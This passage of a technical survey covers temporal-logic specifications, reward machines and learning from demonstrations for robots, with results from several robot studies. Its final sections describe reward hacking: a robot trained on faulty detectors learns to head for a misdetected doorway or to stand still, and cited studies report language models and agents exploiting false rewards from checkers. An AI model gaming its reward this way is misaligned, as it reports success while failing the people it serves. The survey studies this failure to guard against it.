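G (junction ⇒ left) ∨ G (junction ⇒ right)

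An automaton only has to remember the first turn.

This matters less if the owner would be happy with any acceptable route, because rewarding left turns would then be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward on states can make any single deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy doesn't depend on the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also makes clear that the impossibility results concern rewards on the original state space, which a product MDP enlarges. Another option is to use several rewards and accept a policy only if it scores high enough on all of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies.

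Tasks that no reward can express also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably unrepresentative of the tasks people want done, so the exact proportions mean little.

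The same paper gives an efficient linear programming algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or determines that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. This is a serious limitation for a robot that has to use the same reward on a new map.

### Trade-offs, gambles and possibilities

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that are common in practice. The two researchers require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learner in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy.

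The first kind of task combines several objectives. The paper proves that a single reward on states can express such a task only if the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards, assuming the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. A single reward therefore cannot express "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold", except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

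For example, suppose the owner wants the fastest policy that touches gravel on at most 10% of trips:

| Policy | Trips that touch gravel | Average time | Owner's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 8 minutes | 2nd |
| Q | 10% | 7 minutes | 1st |
| R | 20% | 6 minutes | 3rd |

Any weighted sum of risk and time scores Q exactly halfway between P and R, so it can never rank Q first. This is compatible with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result that, in a given environment, a limit on cost has the same effect as a suitable penalty, because their result is about the optimal policy and not how the other policies rank.

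Djeumou's method sets a minimum probability of success, which raises a similar problem. If every policy above the minimum is equally good, no score for individual trajectories can express the objective. Subramani and colleagues explain that a score that favours successful trajectories always favours a higher probability of success, even above the minimum.

Attitudes to risk are also hard to express. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward on states can reproduce this transformed total if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward must work for every conceivable trajectory. Whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the robot has already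 earned, which the current state doesn't record. The formula "earn at least 5" captures a crude version of the preference, since it holds with probability 1 for the safe option and 0.5 for the gamble, but the automaton would have to count the points.

The remaining kind, called modal tasks, concerns what the robot could do. "Always be able to return to the start" doesn't require the robot to go back, only to avoid states it can't return from, such as being at the bottom of a one-way ramp. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising those states, but no single reward can express it in all environments, because the states differ between them.

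LTL can't directly express the rule that return must always be possible, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it quantifies over possible futures. An LTL specification could include a proposition *can-return* and require G can-return, but the labelling function would then have to compute from a map whether a way back exists.

### Unlimited time and limited data

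Even when a formula states the task perfectly, learning a policy for it with a guarantee may be impossible. The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples the learner needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

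*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula allows this guarantee in every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proved that no such guarantee exists for "always stay safe" or "eventually reach the goal".

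The difficulty comes from very small probabilities. Suppose the robot faces two buttons. At each press, one opens the way to the goal with probability p, and the other drops the robot into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Pressing the right button repeatedly reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is, while the wrong button never does. The probability that a learner has seen anything happen after N presses is:

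1 − (1 − p)^N

After 1,000 presses, the chance of having seen anything is 63% if p is 0.001, but only 0.1% if p is one in a million. A learner that has seen nothing can only guess. To choose correctly 90% of the time, it needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) presses, which is about 1,600 in the first case and 1.6 million in the second. Since the learner doesn't know p, no fixed number of presses is enough.

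A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 presses to reach the goal and p is one in a million, even the right button succeeds about 0.01% of the time, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. If p is large enough to matter, the robot can detect it from a reasonable number of samples. Discounting helps in a similar way, because a success in the distant future is worth very little.

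The limit also applies to co-safe formulas, even though a finite stretch of behaviour can prove them true. "Eventually reach the goal", the formula in the button example, is co-safe. The formula ¬gravel U goal has the same problem, but "reach the goal within 100 steps without touching gravel first" is learnable in this sense.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on a version of the button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy in 90% of runs rose steeply as p fell, as the theorem predicts.

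#### Extra knowledge about the environment

Perez and colleagues recover a guarantee for all LTL formulas by adding one more quantity, the ε-recurrence time. This is roughly how long the robot needs to settle into a region it will never leave and visit every state there twice. The number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in this time and the other quantities, but someone has to know the time in advance. They give an upper bound on it based on the smallest transition probability. For 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The true time may be far shorter, but the bound would be little help to the robot's owner.

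More recent work has improved the algorithms without removing this dependence. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents a simple algorithm for "reach the goal" that converges to the best policy with probability 1. It stores one value and one visit count for each state and action, instead of a full model of the transitions. With 300 product states and 4 actions, it stores 1,200 values, while a full model could need 360,000. On standard benchmarks, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method that builds a model.

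But users can't tell from convergence in the limit when to stop training. The algorithm also assumes the robot cannot postpone the end of the task forever, which is false if the robot can shuttle between two road cells. Chang and Bansal note that one can first collapse each region where the robot could stay forever into a single state.

Wen's and Djeumou's hybrid methods avoid the limit because they take the transition probabilities as input. Demonstrations could also help, since one recording of a person pressing a button and reaching the goal shows which button is right, even if p is tiny. The impossibility theorems cover only learners that sample transitions themselves.

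### Attempts to widen the languages

STL's robustness scores an "always" requirement only by its worst moment. A robot that comes as close as 10 cm to a wall once gets the same score as one that stays 10 cm from it for the whole trip. Weighted temporal logics let a user give some parts of a formula more importance than others, but according to *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026), these logics still don't express preferences about where the robot moves.

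#### Fuzzy paths

Grover and colleagues illustrate the need for such preferences with a robot passing an obstacle in a corridor. A single robustness threshold can't capture that a 40 cm deviation from the ideal path may be fine where the corridor is wide but dangerous where the margin is only 50 cm.

Their logic replaces inequalities with fuzzy paths, which give an ideal position and an acceptable spread at every moment. A formula can join paths end to end, offer a choice between them, or switch from one to another when something happens. The closer the robot stays to the ideal position, relative to the spread, the more it satisfies the path.

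Learning a fuzzy path from demonstrations can be as simple as computing the average position and the variation at each moment. This suits matters of degree well, since precision probably matters less where people vary a lot. But averaging makes sense only for demonstrations that do the task the same way. The average of passing an obstacle on the left and on the right goes straight through it, so a learner must keep the two groups separate and join them with "or". The work is at an early stage, with a prototype learner and algorithms that the researchers call naive.

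#### Quantitative reward monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses propositions with values between 0 and 1, such as how close the robot is to the goal. Its quantitative reward monitor is an automaton with registers that store running minimums and maximums. At each step the monitor outputs the formula's current degree of satisfaction, multiplied by a weight, so the robot gets feedback throughout the task instead of a single reward at the end.

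The monitor grows only linearly with the size of the formula. In the experiments, these monitors matched or outperformed yes-or-no monitors on a measure of task completion, and they reduced training time. In some cases they also outperformed hand-written rewards. However, the register for "always" stores a minimum. Once the value has fallen to 0.4, further lapses to 0.4 don't change the register, so the monitor doesn't express "spill as little as possible" unless a proposition measures the total amount spilled.

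#### First-order and stochastic reward machines

Two other extensions make reward machines easier to use without adding much to the behaviour they can specify. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) describes first-order reward machines, whose transitions can use "all" and "any", as in "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". An ordinary reward machine must track which yellow checkpoints the robot has visited, so 2 checkpoints give 4 combinations and 10 give 1,024. A first-order machine needs only one transition for "all yellow checkpoints" and keeps a record of what the robot has seen since the last transition.

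An ordinary reward machine can encode the same task on any one map, but it would need rewriting for a map with more checkpoints, while the first-order version would not. Ardon and colleagues also report that their method learned machines for tasks on which methods for ordinary reward machines failed. The first-order version still relies on memory, but the record of past observations now supplies part of it.

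Stochastic reward machines output a probability distribution over rewards on each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; extended from a 2022 paper) gives the example of a robot that sells ore at fluctuating prices. An algorithm designed for exact rewards may find no machine that fits the data, or may add states to explain the noise. The paper's algorithm searches for a small machine whose average rewards fit the data, given a known limit on the noise.

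They also prove that two machines with the same average rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Stochastic machines therefore help with learning from noisy data, but they can't make a robot risk-averse.

### Which requirements belong in the formula?

A requirement belongs in the formula if a single violation would spoil the task, and in the learned reward if the harm depends on the size of the violation. The soup robot's owner might write a formula requiring it to collect the soup before going to the office and to stay off gravel throughout. Demonstrations could then teach it how much extra time is worth spending to avoid spilling a drop. If the robot has to learn by trial and error how the world responds, the formula should also include a deadline.

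The robot should keep the formula and the reward separate when it plans, because a single reward generally can't express their combination. If the penalty for a spill depends on the stage of the task, the learned reward should be a function of the product state, which pairs the environment's state with the automaton's.

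## What have experiments on robots found?

Most tests of hybrid methods use grids or simulators. For example, the Warthog experiment used a simulated vehicle, and the Kuka test used a simulated arm. A physical robot also drops things, misjudges positions and gets pushed by people. The studies on physical robots are small, and most of them don't infer a reward. Instead, they use the formula to adjust a copied movement, switch between learned movements, or choose among actions that a learned policy proposes.

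### A loss function made from a formula

In 2020, Innes and Ramamoorthy combined demonstrations with LTL formulas on a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. A neural network takes the gripper's starting pose and the positions of nearby objects, and outputs the weights for a dynamic movement primitive, an equation that describes a smooth movement. One part of the equation pulls the gripper towards its goal like a damped spring, and the other bends the path according to the weights.

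Training minimises a weighted sum:

imitation loss + η × constraint loss

The imitation loss is the average squared distance between the learned movement and the demonstration at each moment. The constraint loss measures how far the movement is from satisfying the formula. For a comparison such as a ≤ b, it is max(a − b, 0), so the loss is zero whenever the comparison holds, by any margin. "And" and "always" take the largest of the losses they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the smallest.

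Suppose the delivery robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from gravel, and its distances at three moments are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 metres. The losses are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss for "always" is the largest of these, 0.3. Gradient descent works better with smooth functions, so the method replaces the maximum with γ ln Σ exp(x/γ), which approaches the maximum as γ shrinks. In that limit, a loss of zero guarantees that the movement satisfies the formula.

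Robustness keeps rising as the movement satisfies the formula by a wider margin, but this loss is zero once the formula is satisfied. After that, only the demonstration shapes the movement. Like Wen's bonus, however, the formula is only one term in a sum, so the network's movement can still violate it slightly.

#### Searching for violations

A low loss on the training scenes doesn't guarantee a low loss when someone moves an object slightly. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore train against an adversary:

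1. For each training scene, the algorithm picks a random scene very close to it.
2. It adjusts this scene by gradient descent to minimise the loss of the negated formula. This pushes the objects towards positions where the current movement would break the rule.
3. It updates the network to reduce the constraint loss on the adjusted scene and the imitation loss on the demonstration.

They first tested the method on computer-generated curves, each with three randomly placed objects. "Avoid" required a squared distance of at least 0.1 from one object, and "patrol" required the curve to visit that same object and one other. "Steady" kept the curve between two heights, and "slow" set a speed limit of 0.015. After training on 100 curves for each task, the network had these average constraint losses on 20 new inputs:

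| Training | Avoid | Patrol | Steady | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the formula | 0.0605 | 0.1390 | 0.0286 | 0.0089 |
| With the formula | 0.0272 | 0.0413 | 0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| With the formula and the adversary | 0.0192 | 0.0369 | 0.0002 | 0.0069 |

Most of the improvement came from the formula, and the adversary usually added a little. The adversary helped more on "Steady", where few of the training curves crossed the height limits. The ordinary learner therefore had few violations to learn from, while the adversary kept producing new ones.

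The losses are small but not zero. An "avoid" curve with a loss of 0.0192 comes within a squared distance of about 0.081 of the object instead of 0.1, so it passes about 10% too close. The paper gives only averages, which don't show how many of the 20 curves satisfied the formula. "Slow" barely improved, and a loss of 0.0069 means the top speed was almost 50% over the limit. The imitation loss compares positions at the same moments, so a slower curve falls behind the demonstration unless it takes a shorter path. In an experiment with single demonstrations, the learned curve cut a corner.

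#### Pouring rubber ducks

On the PR2, a person used virtual-reality controllers to demonstrate two tasks, and a camera located the objects. The first task was to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrator found it hard to keep the cup steady from a distance and often tipped it early, so the researchers added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container". As a formula, it is an implication that must always hold:

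G (cup far from the container and above it ⇒ cup upright)

With the formula, the constraint loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot corrected an early wobble and tipped the cup later. It also brought the cup close to the container earlier than the demonstrator had. This made the first half of the implication false, so the cup no longer had to be upright.

The loss function explains this solution. "If far, then upright" is equivalent to "not far, or upright", and the loss for "or" is the smaller of the two parts' losses. The network can therefore reduce whichever loss requires less departure from the demonstration. Here it moved the cup toward the container sooner instead of following the demonstrated path and holding the cup steadier. The demonstrator would probably be happy with this, because the cup still tipped only near the container, but someone who expected the formula to keep the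 cup steady all the way would have been surprised.

In the second task, the robot reached for a red cube. The researchers then also required it to avoid a purple bowl and visit a green cube, neither of which the demonstration did. The constraint loss fell from 0.1143 to 0.0104, but the imitation loss rose from 0.0059 to 0.0710 because the robot had to leave the demonstrated path.

These results show that a formula can change a demonstrated movement in the intended direction. They are weak evidence of reliability, because the paper reports only losses for the robot tasks, not the number of trials or how many ducks were spilled.

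### Recovering from a push

A robot can copy a movement correctly and still fail at the task. *Temporal Logic Imitation* (Wang, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that scoops soup from one bowl and carries it to another. If somebody knocks the soup out of the spoon, a policy that copies only the motion will carry the empty spoon to the second bowl.

They divide the task into modes. A mode is a set of situations that produce the same sensor readings. In the soup task, the sensors report whether the spoon is touching the soup, whether it holds soup, and whether it has reached the target. The demonstrations pass through four modes:

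reaching → scooping → transporting → done

The LTL formula also allows transitions that nobody demonstrated, such as going back from transporting to reaching when the soup falls out. A task automaton built from the formula reads the sensors and selects the next mode, and each mode has its own learned motion policy.

Replanning isn't enough on its own. Suppose the transporting policy tilts the spoon too far whenever it starts from the left. The soup falls out, the automaton sends the robot back for more, and the same thing can happen again, forever. To rule this out, the policy for each mode has to meet two conditions:

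- **Reachability:** from anywhere in the mode, the policy eventually reaches the next mode.
- **Invariance:** the policy doesn't leave the mode before then.

Each policy is a dynamical system, a function that gives a velocity for every position of the gripper. Training makes every path lead to a single point x\*, the attractor, by requiring (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*), a kind of squared distance to the attractor, to shrink along the path. The attractor is the average position at which the demonstrators moved on to the next mode, which ensures reachability.

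Invariance is harder because the robot doesn't know in advance where a mode ends, such as the angle at which the spoon starts to spill. It learns this from failures. When the robot leaves a mode unexpectedly, the algorithm places a flat boundary, called a cut, through its last position inside the mode. The failure lies on one side of the cut, and the attractor and the point where the robot entered the mode lie on the other. When the gripper later approaches the cut from inside, the algorithm reduces the part of its velocity that would carry it across, down to zero at the cut itself, so the gripper slides along the cut instead of crossing it.

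Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour satisfies the formula, assuming that every mode is convex, the number of pushes is finite, pushes lead only to modes that occurred in the demonstrations, and the sensors identify the current mode correctly.

The robot has to cross a boundary to learn where the boundary is, which is acceptable if the result is spilled soup but not if gravel wrecks the wheels.

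In simulation, they measured how often a policy reached its attractor without leaving the mode. They moved the starting points away from the demonstrations by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 5% or 30% of the workspace:

| Policy | No displacement | 5% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that copies the motion | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| The same network with cuts | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
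| Dynamical system | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Dynamical system with cuts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The dynamical system reached 100% with four cuts. The neural network improved with cuts but never reached 100%, because some of its paths stopped in the wrong place.

#### Six people and a bowl of beads

In the physical test, a Franka arm learned from two demonstrations to scoop red beads. Six people who knew nothing about the method then pushed and pulled the arm in five trials each. All 30 trials eventually succeeded. If the true success rate were 90%, 30 successes in 30 trials would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the robot can recover from these disturbances.

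However, the test was easier than the perfect score suggests. The robot could try again as often as it needed to, and it only had to transfer at least one bead. Some participants helped the robot instead of fighting it. No other method was tested under the same pushes, so the trials don't show how much the formula or the cuts contributed.

Hand-tuned distance thresholds detected the two bowls, and either a wrist camera or a person watching in real time detected beads on the spoon. The trials therefore tested recovery when the propositions were nearly correct.

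A second task gives a clearer comparison, although the number of trials isn't given. The arm had to slide an object along an inspection track and then release it. After a large push, a dynamical system with no formula still went to the release point but skipped the inspection. With the automaton, the robot returned to the start of the track and tried again until it completed the inspection.

In a third task, the robot learned from one demonstration to trace a path across coloured tiles. The researchers then changed how it responded to a push by changing the automaton. With one version, the robot restarted from the yellow tile after every mistake, while another version let it restart from the blue tile if it had already reached it. The motion policies stayed the same, so the new recovery behaviour needed no new demonstrations.

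### Editing a learned automaton

*Learning to Plan with Logical Automata* (Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns the automaton itself, as a table of transitions between its states, along with a map of rewards and the effects of the robot's movements. The method plans on the product of the map and the automaton by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from the values of its neighbours. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the method can use errors in predicting the demonstrator's next action to correct the rewards and transitions.

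A person can read and edit the learned table. In the main task, the robot packs a sandwich or a burger into a lunchbox and then packs a banana. In the first automaton state, picking up either the sandwich or the burger leads to the next state. If a person changes the burger's entry to lead back to the first state, the robot ignores the burger and packs the sandwich.

Araki and colleagues compared their method with a neural network that learned a transition table but didn't use it for planning. When trained to pack the banana first, both succeeded about 90% of the time in simulation. When the researchers instead trained them on the original task and then edited their tables, Araki's method succeeded 95% of the time and the other network 1.1%. The other network mostly carried on with the old task because it didn't plan with the edited table.

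The same kind of edit can correct for bad demonstrations. In a simulated driving task, the researchers considered a case in which drivers had taught the car to ignore red lights 10% of the time. The car ran 9.88% of red lights, and changing two numbers in its table reduced this to zero.

Researchers tested a physical Jaco arm, using a motion-capture system to convert the positions of plastic food into a grid and a model trained in simulation to plan the route. They ran 20 trials of the original task and 20 of each of three edited versions, and the arm succeeded in 75 of the 80. Four of the failures happened because the banana slipped out of the arm's hand, and one was due to a bad plan.

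This is the best trial count in the early work, and it shows that edits to the automaton carry over to a real arm. But the experiment didn't test a competing method on the arm. The simulated success rate on the original task was only 83%, so the arrangements on the table were probably easier than the simulated ones. The demonstrations also came from a shortest-path algorithm, not from people.

During training, the learner needed the automaton's current state at every step, which the researchers later described as almost equivalent to knowing the automaton in advance. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations*, removed this requirement by treating the automaton's states as hidden variables. They used this method on a real robot arm to pack a lunchbox and open a locked cabinet.

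### Rewards from the automaton

The reward can also come entirely from the formula, with demonstrations used only to speed up learning. In *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, Li, Ma and Belta (2018) trained a Baxter arm to touch a red, a green and a blue disk, either in that order or in any order.

At each step, the reward is the robustness of the condition for leaving the current automaton state. In the ordered task, the gripper must first come within 5 cm of the red disk, so at a distance of 20 cm the reward is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. Once the gripper reaches the red disk, the automaton changes state and the reward depends on the gripper's distance from the green disk.

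People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by moving the arm by hand. The learner first imitated these demonstrations, then trained in a simulator while gradually giving them less weight. Li and colleagues report that the policies transferred to the physical robot without further training.

The automaton-based policies took about 35 steps on average for either task, while policies trained with hand-written rewards took 93 to 100 steps, where 100 was the limit. Demonstrations made training the automaton-based policies much quicker and more stable, but the final policies were almost equally fast without them.

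The comparison doesn't show that the formula produced a better reward. The hand-written rewards measured the distance to the next disk in nearly the same way. The larger difference is that the automaton-based policy received the automaton's state as an input, and its training episodes started from random stages of the task. The other policies learned in the original MDP, without that memory. Li and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to the automaton's structure. The final evaluation used 10 trials, and it is unclear from the paper whether they took place on the robot or in the simulator.

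### Composing learned behaviours at runtime

More recent methods can follow formulas written after training. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) present one in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly. With 7 propositions, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 different five-step instructions of the form "first this, then that". Nobody can demonstrate them all, so their method learns short behaviours and does not use the formula in training.

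They also address the problem that robustness can give a robot no guidance until it succeeds. If the robot has to turn on a light and the only proposition is whether the light is on, the robustness is −1 whether the hand is just missing the switch or moving away from it.

The method trains two models on the same demonstrations. One is a diffusion policy, which proposes short sequences of actions by gradually turning random noise into plausible movements. The other predicts which propositions will be true after the next change. It learns that a small movement towards the switch usually comes before the light turns on, even though the light is still off when the movement ends.

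At runtime, a program converts the formula into an automaton and repeats these steps:

1. The diffusion policy proposes several action sequences.
2. The second model predicts the outcome of each one.
3. The automaton converts these outcomes into probabilities for its next state q′.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest expected value of γ^d(q′), where d(q′) is the number of transitions from q′ to an accepting state.

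Suppose a robot has picked up a box of crackers and must pour some into the left bowl. Pouring left completes the task, which is worth 1. Pouring right leaves the automaton one transition from completion, which is worth 0.9 if γ is 0.9. A movement that has an 80% chance of leading to the left bowl and otherwise leads to the right one scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. A movement with a 10% chance of leading to the left bowl scores 0.91, so the robot chooses the first movement.

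In a simple navigation task, the method was trained only on trips to single goals. It then followed three much more complicated formulas in all 50 simulated runs of each, while the best earlier method succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs. In CALVIN, a simulated table with a drawer, a sliding door and switches, the method's average success rate on six combined instructions was 94.3%.

The CALVIN experiments also exposed a failure in two earlier methods that generate a predicted sequence of states along with the actions. The predicted states satisfied the formula for the requested goal in every trial, but the robot often failed to achieve the goal because its actions didn't produce those states. For example, the plan might show a drawer closing when the motor commands didn't close it.

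Robustness is still useful for geometric rules. An optional step predicts the robot's path and adjusts its actions to increase the robustness of a safety rule. In three simulated tasks, this step raised the rate of completing the task without breaking the rule from 42% to 98%, from 0% to 82%, and from 0% to 98%.

#### Pouring crackers

The physical experiment used a UR5e arm and 130 demonstrations of pouring crackers into the left bowl, the right bowl or both. A camera system tracked the box and supplied the propositions. The researchers tested five instructions:

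- pour into the left bowl
- pour into the right bowl
- pour left without entering an unsafe region
- pour left and keep the box upright until it is near the bowl
- keep alternating between the left and right bowls.

Each method had 20 trials on each of the first four instructions. The comparison method ranked proposals from the same diffusion policy by robustness, and it did substantially worse. This comparison is better controlled than those in the earlier robot studies because both methods chose from the same learned behaviours.

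The robot completed the alternating task in all five trials, each lasting three full cycles. Five trials are too few to establish high reliability, since a method with a 60% success rate would succeed in all five about 8% of the time. Some demonstrations had already included both bowls, so the main new element was repeating the sequence.

Zoellner and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for their method. The robot plans only as far as the next change in the propositions, so it can make a choice that helps immediately but blocks a later step. The method also predicts each proposition separately, which can be inaccurate when a transition depends on a particular combination of propositions. It can't follow instructions about objects for which it has no propositions.

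Quartey's dissertation, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), describes a related approach called PACTS. Its learned skills generate actions together with predictions of their symbolic effects, so a planner can combine skills, monitor progress and replan after a failure.

### Formulas for large pretrained policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It can perform many tasks, but an instruction such as "circle the table" doesn't specify how far away to stay. Several studies in 2026 added temporal logic to VLAs or to diffusion policies. The following results come from simulations and standard benchmarks.

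In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an existing VLA an STL formula as an extra input. They first trained it to imitate flights that satisfied a given formula. They then trained it on pairs of similar flights to prefer the one that satisfied the formula over the one that violated it. In a quadcopter simulator, the share of flights that satisfied their formulas rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points across the benchmarks, including those with formulas new to the model. Success at the original written task fell by at most 1.8 points. The formula influences the network's output but doesn't restrict it, so the model can still break a rule.

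A formula can also replace the ordinary-language instruction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, using chains of five tasks in the CALVIN simulator. Their model completed 62.3% of the chains, compared with 48.6% for a model that received ordinary language. A model that received formulas without special pretraining completed only 30.8%, so formulas helped only when the model had been pretrained to use them. The simulator issued one task at a time, so the experiment did not test whether the model could follow a single long formula.

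The formula can instead guide a policy without retraining it. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) uses a learned model to predict the results of a diffusion policy's actions, then adjusts the actions to increase the STL robustness. On a benchmark task in which an arm moves a can, violations fell from over 80% for the baseline methods to 4%, and the arm still completed the task every time.

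### Learned rewards and direct constraints

Among the studies with physical robots, only Araki's infers a reward from demonstrations. Li's takes its reward from the task formula. Innes and Ramamoorthy change a movement directly, Wang's method switches between motion policies and restricts them, and Zoellner's selects from a policy's proposals.

The robot trials are therefore mainly evidence about imitation with formulas. They show that a formula or an editable automaton can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but they don't test whether a formula helps a robot find the right reward among several that fit the demonstrations. Testing that would require training one reward learner with the formula and one without, then running both on the same robot in a new situation.

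| Study | Robot and task | Source of the formula | Comparison | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2018 | Baxter, touching three disks | Written by hand | Hand-written rewards | 10 per policy, on the robot or in simulation | About 35 steps, compared with 93 to 100 |
| Araki and colleagues, 2019 | Jaco, packing a lunchbox | Automaton learned from demonstrations, then edited by hand | None on the robot | 80 | 75 successes |
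| Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020 | PR2, pouring and reaching | Written by hand | The same learner without the formula | Not reported | Constraint loss down by 95% and 91% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Franka, scooping beads while people push it | Written by hand | None in these trials | 30 | All succeeded eventually |
| Zoellner and colleagues, 2026 | UR5e, pouring crackers | Written by hand | The same policy with proposals ranked by robustness | 20 per method on each of four formulas, 5 on the fifth | Better than the comparison, and 5 of 5 on the fifth |

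## What happens when the robot misjudges the propositions?

Every guarantee in a hybrid method depends on the labelling function. If a planner computes that the delivery robot will satisfy ¬gravel U goal with probability 0.95, the calculation assumes that the automaton reads correct labels. Even with a correct formula, if the robot's detector mistakes a neighbour's doorway for the goal, the automaton moves to Arrived and the delivery counts as a success.

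### One false report is enough

Suppose the detector wrongly reports the goal in 1% of steps, and the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false report in n steps is:

1 − 0.99^n

If the detector has an independent 1% chance of falsely reporting arrival at each step, the chance that the automaton wrongly enters Arrived is 63% within 100 steps and 99% within 500. The automaton can't leave Arrived, so later correct readings don't help. To keep the risk at 1% over 100 steps, the detector could make only about one such error in 10,000 steps.

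False gravel reports send the automaton to Failed and also damage the training data. Wen's method replays each demonstration through the automaton, so a 1% chance of a false gravel report at each step would put about 63% of flawless 100-step demonstrations in Failed. Missing the goal once matters little if the robot stays there long enough for the detector to check again. But if the detector misses the only gravel cell on the route, the automaton stays in Travelling even though the robot has violated the task specification.

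Even when a detector is 99% accurate, a large share of its positive reports can be false if the thing it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, both in cells with a machine and in cells without one. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the sensor correctly reports a machine in about 1.8% of steps and falsely reports one in about 1.0%, so only 65% of its reports of a machine are correct.

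### Correlated errors

Real errors are rarely independent. A camera that mistakes a doorway for the goal will probably do so again in the next frame. The average error rate below is always 1%, but the errors are grouped differently:

| When the errors occur | False acceptance within 100 steps | If acceptance requires two reports in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 63% | 1% |
| In blocks of 10 steps | 10% | 10% |
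| In all 100 steps or in none | 1% | 1% |

Correlation between the detector's errors makes false acceptance rarer if the robot's route is independent of those errors. However, it also means that the obvious fix, a second look at the same doorway, produces the same mistake.

### Training can find the errors

A robot trained on detected propositions may learn to go where the detector is wrong. Suppose the real goal is 8 steps away, a doorway that the detector mistakes for the goal is 3 steps away, and the reward for reaching Arrived shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. The doorway is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 and the real goal 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the policy that maximizes the detected reward goes to the doorway. Every delivery then fails, even if the detector is right in 99 cells out of 100.

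The robot can benefit from exploiting the detector's errors even when they are independent, because waiting gives the detector more chances to make one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% rate of false reports and a goal 100 steps away, a penalty of 0.002 per move is enough to make standing still a better policy than heading for the goal.

The same problem appears in language-model training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, mostly in training where the checker's verdict is the reward. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's maths score only from about 76% to 72%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still be harmful,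 though, and another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. They also have more opportunities to do damage with an automaton, because it can accept at any step, while these checkers give one verdict per response.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found similar behaviour in agents in simulated worlds. They used vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text, to reward behaviour that resembled what an instruction described. These agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents settled on easy actions that received false rewards, such as moving in one direction. False positives lowered the final scores more than false negatives did.

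Newer VLMs can still produce too many false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found this when it asked a VLM for a direct yes or no on whether a robot had succeeded. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced the false positives on 40 hand-labelled trajectories, but a threshold like this can't remove those that the VLM rates above it.

### Tracking a belief over the automaton state

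Instead of committing to one automaton state, a robot can keep a probability for each. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways of tracking the state:

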